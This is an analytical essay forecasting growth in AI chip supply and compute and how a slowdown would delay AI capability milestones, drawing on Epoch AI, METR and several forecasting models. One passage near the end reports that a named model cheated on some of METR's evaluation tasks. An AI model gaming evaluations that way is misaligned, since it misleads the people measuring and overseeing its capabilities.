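Dean's forecast of the stock is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's figures show faster growth than Dean expected partly because they start lower, at about 7 million chips at the beginning of the year, tripling to 20 million, compared with Dean's starting figure of 8.5 million. Both sets of numbers are rough. Epoch AI gives most of its estimates for particular chips a range of about 1.5-fold in either direction, and it leaves out smaller designers. The year 2025 was also an easy test of the forecast, which came out in April, when designers had already ordered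 many of that year's chips.

Sales in 2026 are a better test. If they follow the 2.5-fold trend for the whole year, they will reach at least Dean's figure of 25 million H100-equivalents. Growth had already slowed to that rate from roughly 6-fold in 2023. In October, Epoch AI saw some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between two generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet counted any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

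Quarterly figures fluctuate more when new chip generations arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, some 65 per cent more than in the second. Those chips were also about 1.2 times as powerful on average, so the total computing power shipped doubled. That matches almost a year of growth in Dean's forecast, but it comes from one product line during a changeover between generations.

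A calculation based on spending gives almost the same growth rate as Dean's 2.23. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and each dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing power than the year before. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2. Growth in 2025 was higher than this, so Epoch AI gives a range of 2- to 3-fold.

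The computing capacity of the stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to an Epoch AI index that also counts memory and the links between chips. The lower figure suits a forecast of training runs, but a forecast of how many AI researchers a company can run at once would be too low if it used only that figure.

### Which input is scarcest now

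Packaging was the main limit on AI chip supply from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory ran short instead. In May 2026, all three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had sold nearly everything they could make, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV lithography machines. Epoch AI also found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, although part of this increase came from designs that use more memory.

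Packaging capacity has grown about as fast as Dean assumed. Epoch AI uses industry estimates of around 37,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives an estimate of 130,000 for the end of 2026, so capacity has nearly doubled in each of the last two years. TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028. If that means the end of 2028, capacity growth will slow to about 1.4-fold a year, and packaging alone could then limit growth in chip production to not much more than the 1.25-fold a year that Dean expected from wafers.

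Wafers themselves ran short earlier than Dean expected. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reported in September that TSMC had too little capacity in packaging and in its two most advanced processes, 3nm and 2nm. Epoch AI's figure of 12 per cent for AI's share of advanced wafers in 2025 also covers older processes. Rubin and other new AI chips need 3nm, so their designers are competing for a much smaller supply of wafers.

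TSMC confirmed the shortage on its October earnings call. The company expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to the Korean article *TSMC sees no sign of slowing chip demand* (Park, 2026). But in a Chinese account of the call, *TSMC's quarterly profit hits a record* (Zheng, 2026), chief executive C.C. Wei says that the gap between wafer supply and demand is still large and that he can't tell whether it will grow or shrink. In December, Broadcom was short of wafers, packaging, optical components and circuit boards, according to *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

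This evidence doesn't establish which input is scarcest. TSMC makes wafers and packages chips but doesn't make HBM, so its executives can't show that more wafers would mean more finished chips. Memory was probably the tightest limit in 2025 and early 2026, and 3nm wafers had become a serious limit by the autumn. Because several inputs are short at once, expanding any one of them will probably add few chips.

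An early wafer shortage doesn't mean that growth has already fallen to Dean's later rate. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 per cent a year, but Park reports that most of the new capacity will go to advanced processes. Zheng adds that TSMC expects to double its 2nm output in 2027 and plans three more 3nm fabs. AI companies can also take wafers from phone makers, but the number is limited because smartphones bring in only 21 per cent of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brings in 68 per cent.

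EUV machines could limit growth in the longer run. *Europe 2031*, a scenario that builds on Dean's work, forecasts that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. It assumes that about 700 EUV machines will exist by then and that half of their capacity will go to AI. Between 2026 and 2031, they could then make enough chips to fill data centres with a total power of 390 to 430 gigawatts, and the scenario expects about 370. *Europe 2031* measures compute by the power it uses, so its growth rates leave out improvements in chip efficiency, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts at roughly 40 per cent a year. If that continued, processing performance would still grow about 1.75-fold in 2031.

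### Do larger investments take longer?

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth in compute would soon slow for a different reason. Nobody knows how much money a far larger AI system will earn, so investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns after each one, which they can do only once the new chips are working. Larger projects have longer lead times, meaning that more time passes between planning them and using them.

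| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | less than $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a fab upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new fab built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

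From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large. It also noted that companies sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

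Spending has since accelerated. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling every year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

But AI companies have avoided some of the waiting by using chips that already existed. Anthropic, for example, got hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents by renting the whole of xAI's first Colossus data centre. A company can grow faster than the chip industry in this way for as long as other users have chips to give up. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, so they use 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80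 per cent after five. From then on, they can't grow much faster than chip production and have to wait for new fabs.

New fabs may also arrive sooner than Epoch AI assumed. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional 3nm fab in Tainan that should start volume production in the first half of 2028 (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC earnings call*). It also moved the start of production at its second Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027. The Tainan fab would take less than two years from announcement to production, but comparing this with 4 to 5 years isn't fair, because TSMC may have started planning before the announcement and already has factories in Tainan. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years but only five or six abroad, so a conflict in Taiwan could disrupt much of the new supply.

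The predicted slowdown hasn't happened so far. The argument could still hold for the largest investments, since a company that has run out of chips to rent has to wait for a fab to be built. A forecaster who expects compute to grow at its recent rate into the 2030s has to explain how investors will pay for fabs years before they know whether anyone will need them. One possible answer is that customers will finance their suppliers' factories, as some have offered to do for SK Hynix.

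### Power and money

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Limited electricity could widen the gap between chips sold and chips running, since a single chip draws around 1,000 watts. For now, chip supply seems to be a tighter limit than electricity. TSMC told investors that demand still exceeded what it could make, and that it had checked its customers' finances and power supplies and sent a team to inspect American data centre projects. But TSMC had a reason to sound confident, because chip shares were falling that day over fears that AI companies would run out of money.

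Those fears have some basis. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track in June to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They have to fund any spending above that cash flow by borrowing, raising money from investors or using their savings. If the industry spends $1 trillion on AI in 2027, as Epoch AI thinks possible, and spending keeps growing by 70 per cent a year, it will reach about $5 trillion in 2030. If spending instead stays at $1 trillion, annual output of computing power will still grow by about 30 per cent a year, as long as each dollar keeps buying that much more.

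## How slower growth in computing power delays forecast dates

If wafers run short or spending on chips levels off, compute will keep growing, but more slowly. How much this delays a milestone depends largely on whether algorithmic efficiency also improves more slowly.

Suppose a developer needs 1,000 times its present effective compute to reach a milestone, and each year its training compute grows 3.4-fold and its algorithmic efficiency 6-fold. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, it needs a gain of 3 and gets 0.53 a year from compute and 0.78 from efficiency, so it takes 3 ÷ 1.31, or 2.3 years. If the logarithmic growth of compute is halved, compute grows 1.8-fold a year (the square root of 3.4) and the milestone takes 3 ÷ 1.04, or 2.9 years, a delay of about seven months.

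| Case | Factors of ten per year | Time to 1,000x | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input slows | 1.31 | 2.3 years | none |
| Compute slows, efficiency still grows 6-fold | 1.04 | 2.9 years | 7 months |
| Compute slows, efficiency slows in proportion to 2.4-fold | 0.65 | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |

The same slowdown in compute growth delays forecast dates about four times as long if gains in algorithmic efficiency slow with it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a small set of equations to derive the case where the two slow in proportion, and they forecast time horizon on that basis.

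### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

The derivation starts with time horizon as a function of effective compute:

H = F(C × A)

where H is the time horizon and C × A is effective compute, as before. F can have almost any smooth shape. What matters is its elasticity, ε, the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. If ε were 0.5, a developer would have to quadruple effective compute to double time horizon. Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its two parts add up:

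growth of H = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

These are logarithmic growth rates, as in the table above.

The second equation describes research. Whitfill and colleagues borrow it from the economics of innovation:

growth of A is proportional to X<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

where X is experiment compute and λ measures how much extra experiments help. This is Kwa's equation for algorithmic progress, with the same β for how quickly improvements get harder, except that experiment compute is the only thing that goes into research effort.

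When experiment compute grows steadily, the equation settles into a balance. If efficiency grows slowly, X<sup>λ</sup> outruns A<sup>β</sup> and progress speeds up. If efficiency grows quickly, ideas get harder to find faster than new chips can make up for it, and progress slows down. The growth rate stops changing when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of X

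Efficiency therefore grows only as fast as growth in the supply of experiments allows. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that when compute grows at its recent rate, the system gets halfway to this balance within months, so they ignore the adjustment period.

They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and the equations combine into

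growth of H = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Time horizon and research compute have both grown at fairly constant rates, so ε must have been constant as well. Whitfill and colleagues assume it will stay constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon, so each doubling of time horizon takes twice as long.

The evidence for steady growth comes from METR's measurements of models' time horizons and from OpenAI's spending between 2018 and 2025, which Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. To convert spending into compute, they had to make some guesses about which chips OpenAI used and how efficiently it used them. On a logarithmic chart, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons rose at nearly the same rate. But OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year, so these trends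 alone can't establish that growth in compute caused the progress.

### Leaving researchers out

The model's research equation has no term for labour, so a company's algorithms would improve no faster if it hired a thousand times as many researchers or got an AI that does their work. This rules out software-only acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. They chose it because a shortage of compute could plausibly be limiting research, and because it makes the result simple. If software-only acceleration does begin, their forecast will no longer apply.

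The paper's appendix adds human researchers to the equation, giving labour a weight of 0.67 and experiment compute 0.33. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. In the 1,000x example, the increase would then take 4.2 years, still much closer to the proportional case than to the case where efficiency is unaffected. If hiring slowed along with chip purchases, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both, the reduction would return to 50 per cent. This version leaves out AI labour, which could grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year.

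### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the elasticity is constant, models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute should fall on a straight line when their time horizons are plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. The slope should be the same for every such family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes trained in much the same way. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

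Whitfill and colleagues then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, letting each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level. The slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (an R-squared of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size, which affects how efficiently training uses compute, differed between sizes. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training result, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

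The adjusted slope is about 0.45, so doubling time horizon takes roughly 4.6 times as much effective compute. The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but it is based on only two model families and still levels off slightly. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. The fit also supports only the first equation. The long delay in the 1,000x example depends on what makes algorithms improve, which comparing models that share the same algorithms can't show.

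Later work casts some doubt on the straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If some of the Llama and Qwen models fall within the easy range, the slope fitted to them overstates how much time horizon developers can gain from more compute today. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly again, so a constant but lower elasticity could still be right for current models.

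### Four years late, or seven

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029 to 2030 pace. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028, and more slowly after that.

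If time horizon continued on its old trend, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2029. With slower growth in computing power, it would reach that point in 2033. The delay is only two years for one-week tasks, but seven years for one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability.

Harder milestones slip further because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. A month of work is about four times as long as a week, so moving from a one-week milestone to a one-month milestone takes two more doublings, which add two years to the delay. Each doubling therefore takes around 19 months, about a year longer than the 7 months it took on the old trend. These figures are rough because the published delays are in whole years. A milestone that AI reaches before 2028 isn't delayed, while one that is still five doublings away in 2028 comes about five years late.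 At any given date, AI's time horizon is several times shorter at 80 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent, so milestones at 80 per cent have more doublings left at the slower pace.

The delays are longer if returns to compute diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the elasticity to fall as compute rises, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improved slightly, to an R-squared of 0.972, and the forecast delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. They consider the delay in their main forecast a lower bound if returns diminish at all. However, the evidence for the five extra years is weak, because it comes from a slight curve in 30 data points.

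### Time horizons have run ahead of the forecast

At the beginning of 2026, the longest time horizon that METR had measured was about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but it has grown faster than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

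From a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month is about two doublings. The table counts forward from November 2026.

| Doubling time from now on | One-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months, the recent pace | mid-2027 |
| 7 months, the 2019 to 2025 average | early 2028 |
| 19 months, the slow phase of the forecast | early 2030 |

Even if the slow phase began immediately, AI would reach the milestone about three years before 2033. New measurements have made the 2033 date outdated, and the 2029 date that Whitfill and colleagues gave for the old trend also looks too late.

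The starting point of 40 hours is uncertain. Before the November update, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as success. METR considered none of the three measurements robust.

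Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift the dates in the table by four months at the recent pace of growth, but by almost two years at the slowest pace.

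AI also does much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, time horizons estimated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The 80 per cent threshold may exaggerate the gap, since AI could never reach it if one in five delegated tasks were impossible or badly specified.

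But if AI has to close a 33-fold gap before it can do a month of real work, it needs another five doublings. All five would take 18 months at the recent pace, or eight years if each took 19 months. Slower compute growth would then hardly delay the benchmark milestone, which is close, but could delay the practical one by years.

### Larger spending plans still imply a slowdown

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. In February 2026, it told investors it was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported an increase in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that a presentation from the same month listed $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, though this figure may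 not cover the same categories as the February target.

The model depends on how fast compute grows, and growth can be slower even when total spending is larger. The table starts from the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2026. For each five-year total, it shows the steady growth rate in spending that would reach it, and the resulting growth in compute if each dollar buys 30 per cent more every year.

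| Total for 2026 to 2030 | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45-fold | 1.9-fold |
| $750 billion | 1.57-fold | 2.0-fold |
| $856 billion | 1.64-fold | 2.1-fold |

In 2026, OpenAI's spending tripled, which at the same prices means about 3.9 times as much compute. Even the largest plan therefore implies a marked slowdown. Under the proportionality rule, growth of 2.1-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to about 11. Growth may be less even than this, staying fast for another year or two and then slowing more sharply.

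OpenAI might also spend less than it plans. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, estimates that OpenAI's disclosed contracts total $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to the Chinese report *Bernstein: OpenAI's computing infrastructure spending may reach $614 billion by 2030* (Yang, 2026). Delayed data centres or cancelled projects would reduce this spending, and new contracts would increase it.

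The figures for 2026 also test the proportionality rule. A doubling time of 3.6 months means time horizon grows tenfold a year. Since OpenAI's compute and time horizon used to grow at nearly the same rate, the rule would require compute to grow about tenfold too. A 3.9-fold increase in compute explains only about 60 per cent of the growth in time horizon on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI may have moved compute from other uses into research, and developers may have had a one-time gain from new training methods. AI may also have started to speed up the research, which the model does not allow for.

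### How much AI labour would explain

Anthropic provides the best evidence on that last possibility. METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz (2026) gives a range of about 1.3- to 3-fold in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI would have to help to produce that doubling. Because training compute contributes part of overall progress, efficiency would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace if compute grew no faster than before.

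Researchers also need experiments to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, and informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold.

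In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, no amount of AI labour could have this effect, so METR's finding counts against their central assumption. It is hard for outsiders to judge how strongly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster than usual, the compute-only equation can still explain part of the acceleration.

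### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's simplified model for METR gives AI labour a place in research. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Research effort, R, depends on both people and chips:

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup>

where L is human labour, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute, and α and ζ are the weights of labour and compute. Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do yet. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining tenth and get through the whole job ten times as fast. The rest of the loop works as described earlier, with f rising along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

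The steepness of that curve, v, determines how quickly greater ability turns into automation. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. To go from 50 to 99 per cent automation, effective compute must rise about 1,000-fold if 1/v is 1.5, and about 240 million-fold if it is 4.2. The 1,000x example at the start therefore corresponds to Kwa's most optimistic case.

In Kwa's series, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then falls to 2-fold in 2030 and gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10 per cent a year afterwards. Efficiency initially improves 5-fold a year, and AI can do between a quarter and half of the research tasks in January 2026. The median run reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032.

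This date depends most on β, the rate at which software improvements get harder to find, and v, which sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Neither moves the median past 2036 across most of its range. With β at 0.9, close to Kwa's maximum of 1, the median is still 2034. It passes 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, which means that going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes at least 37 times as much effective compute. The relative weight of labour and compute has little effect, because both grow quickly in the model.

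### Why compute seems to matter less in Kwa's model

Kwa used the same compute series in every run, so the absence of chip supply from Kwa's list of important inputs doesn't mean it is unimportant. Setting every parameter to the middle of its range and solving the equations with slower compute growth would give a rough estimate of its effect.

| Compute series | 99 per cent automation |
|---|---|
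| Kwa's series | about 2033 |
| Logarithmic growth halved from 2029 | about 2036 |
| Logarithmic growth halved from 2026 | about 2040 |

The first row is close to Kwa's median. Halving compute growth from the beginning delays the milestone by about seven years, roughly as much as moving an important parameter to an extreme value. Kwa gives compute at least 65 per cent of the weight in research effort, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress considerably, as it does for Whitfill and colleagues. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. But Kwa counts slower growth in compute and human labour from around 2030 as a wall, and a chip shortage could cause that slowdown.

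The two forecasts differ partly because the slowdown comes at different times. In Kwa's series, compute growth drops only around 2030, when effective compute has already covered nearly two thirds of the logarithmic distance to 99 per cent automation. Whitfill and colleagues have the slowdown begin around 2028, when most of their harder milestones are still several doublings away. They also reduce efficiency growth as soon as compute growth falls, whereas in Kwa's equations it slows over a few years because research on existing chips still produces new ideas.

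The other difference is AI labour, which partly makes up for missing chips in Kwa's model. How far it can do so depends on α, v and β. Near full automation, with chips and staff held constant, the growth rate of efficiency changes in proportion to

A<sup>αv − β</sup>

Software-only acceleration, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner without more chips, requires αv to be larger than β. If αv is smaller, improvements get harder faster than automation can compensate, and progress slows down without more chips. Within Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the acceleration never happens, though the margin is narrow. If labour and compute had equal weight, as Cotra assumes, α could be 0.5 and αv could reach 0.33, just above the lowest β. A chip shortage would then delay the start of the acceleration, but progress could keep speeding up afterwards without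 a growing supply of chips.

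## How fast algorithms improve, and whether improvement depends on chips

Researchers cannot measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they look at how much AI models have improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better methods and data. For years, most forecasters assumed that efficiency grew about 3-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traces this figure to a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models, which put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

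Companies adopted better algorithms and bought more chips in the same years, so it is hard to tell which improved their models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could lower the 22,000-fold estimate to about 2,200-fold. The estimated yearly improvement would then fall from 2.8-fold to about 2.2-fold.

### The 6-fold estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two by first measuring what compute does on its own. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Most benchmarks are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones, but models that took several of them link the easy tests to the hard ones. Ho and colleagues then assumed that

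capability = k × ln F + b

where F is the number of operations in a model's training, k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

Meta trained each of its LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families in four sizes with a single recipe. Within a family b stays the same, so the differences between sizes reveal k, which averages 0.168. With k fixed, Ho and colleagues could calculate b for every other model. Among models that were the most capable at their release, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew each year by a factor of

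e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup> = 5.9

or about 6-fold. Among the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the rate was about 9-fold.

The weak point is k, because it comes from only twelve models and the three families disagree.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
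| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result least, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

A higher estimate of algorithmic efficiency doesn't necessarily bring a forecast date forward. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, whichever family is used to estimate k. A lower k attributes more of that gain to algorithms and less to chips, but it also means that the next milestone needs more effective compute.

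The choice of efficiency estimate does affect how much a chip shortage would slow capability growth. Suppose compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year, which is about what the formula needs to produce the observed gain. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves and b keeps rising as before, capability grows 27 per cent more slowly with the LLaMA 2 figures and 16 per cent more slowly with the LLaMA 3.1 figures. Under the proportionality rule described earlier, the slowdown is 50 per cent in both cases. Whether algorithmic progress depends on chips therefore affects the forecast of a shortage more than the choice between these efficiency estimates does.

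Other estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to predict text as well as the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) also puts recent gains in text prediction somewhat below 3-fold a year, but estimates 4.5-fold a year across all stages. Epoch AI thinks the full rate could be 10-fold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by almost a factor of ten.

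### What Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders have to guess how much compute recent models used. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time. That is less than a third of Dean's estimate for a large OpenAI training run in 2024.

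*AI doesn't need ever more chips to get stronger* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same explanation. He said better training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same compute or even less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" models may not include the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable.

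Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If so, efficiency estimates that rely on them are too low. Suppose an analyst finds a 36-fold gain over two years, or 6-fold a year, but the newer model used only a third of the compute the analyst assumed. The true gain is then 108-fold, or 10.4-fold a year.

The disclosure covers the training of released models but not the experiments behind them, which use most of a developer's research compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company could therefore train a better model each year with the same compute and still need many more chips for the experiments that make those improvements possible.

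### Reproducing an old capability

The compute needed to match an existing model falls faster than efficiency improves at the frontier. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated the rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, the study tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability. This minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

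A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected in a comment that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient algorithms with enormous amounts of compute. Including such models can make algorithms appear to improve faster than they did. Suppose a company reaches a new level of capability with 100 units of compute, when the best methods of the day would have needed only 25. A year later, a rival reaches the same level with 5 units. The compute used to reach that level fell 20-fold, but the best methods improved only 5-fold.

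Prices also fall faster than efficiency improves. Genewein and colleagues compare estimates that training efficiency improves 3- to 6-fold a year with a 5- to 13-fold yearly fall in the price of getting a given benchmark score from an AI service. Cheaper hardware and competition between providers also contribute to the fall in prices. Forecasting when the first company will reach a milestone requires the frontier rate, while the catch-up rate is useful mainly for estimating how soon others will follow.

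### Gains that need large training runs

All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small Transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, with and without particular improvements. They varied

- the activation function, a formula that each artificial neuron applies
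- the method for keeping track of word order
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range
- the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step
- the optimiser, which decides how to change it.

Most of these improvements saved less than half of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of model that reads text one piece at a time. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer and adding the later improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. That is less than the 21.7 times they would get by multiplying the separate effects, because some of the effects overlap.

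Next, they trained models of different sizes, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for Transformers and up to 20.5 million for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. The later improvements to Transformers, by contrast, saved about the same proportion at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues found that one other change, a new rule for choosing model size, matters more in larger runs. Developers' old rule made big models too large for the amount of text they learned from. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that model size and training text should grow together. The old rule wasted little compute in small runs, but the waste grew with the size of the run.

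Extending these results to a typical notable model of 2023, with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> training operations, gives the following gains since the LSTM.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

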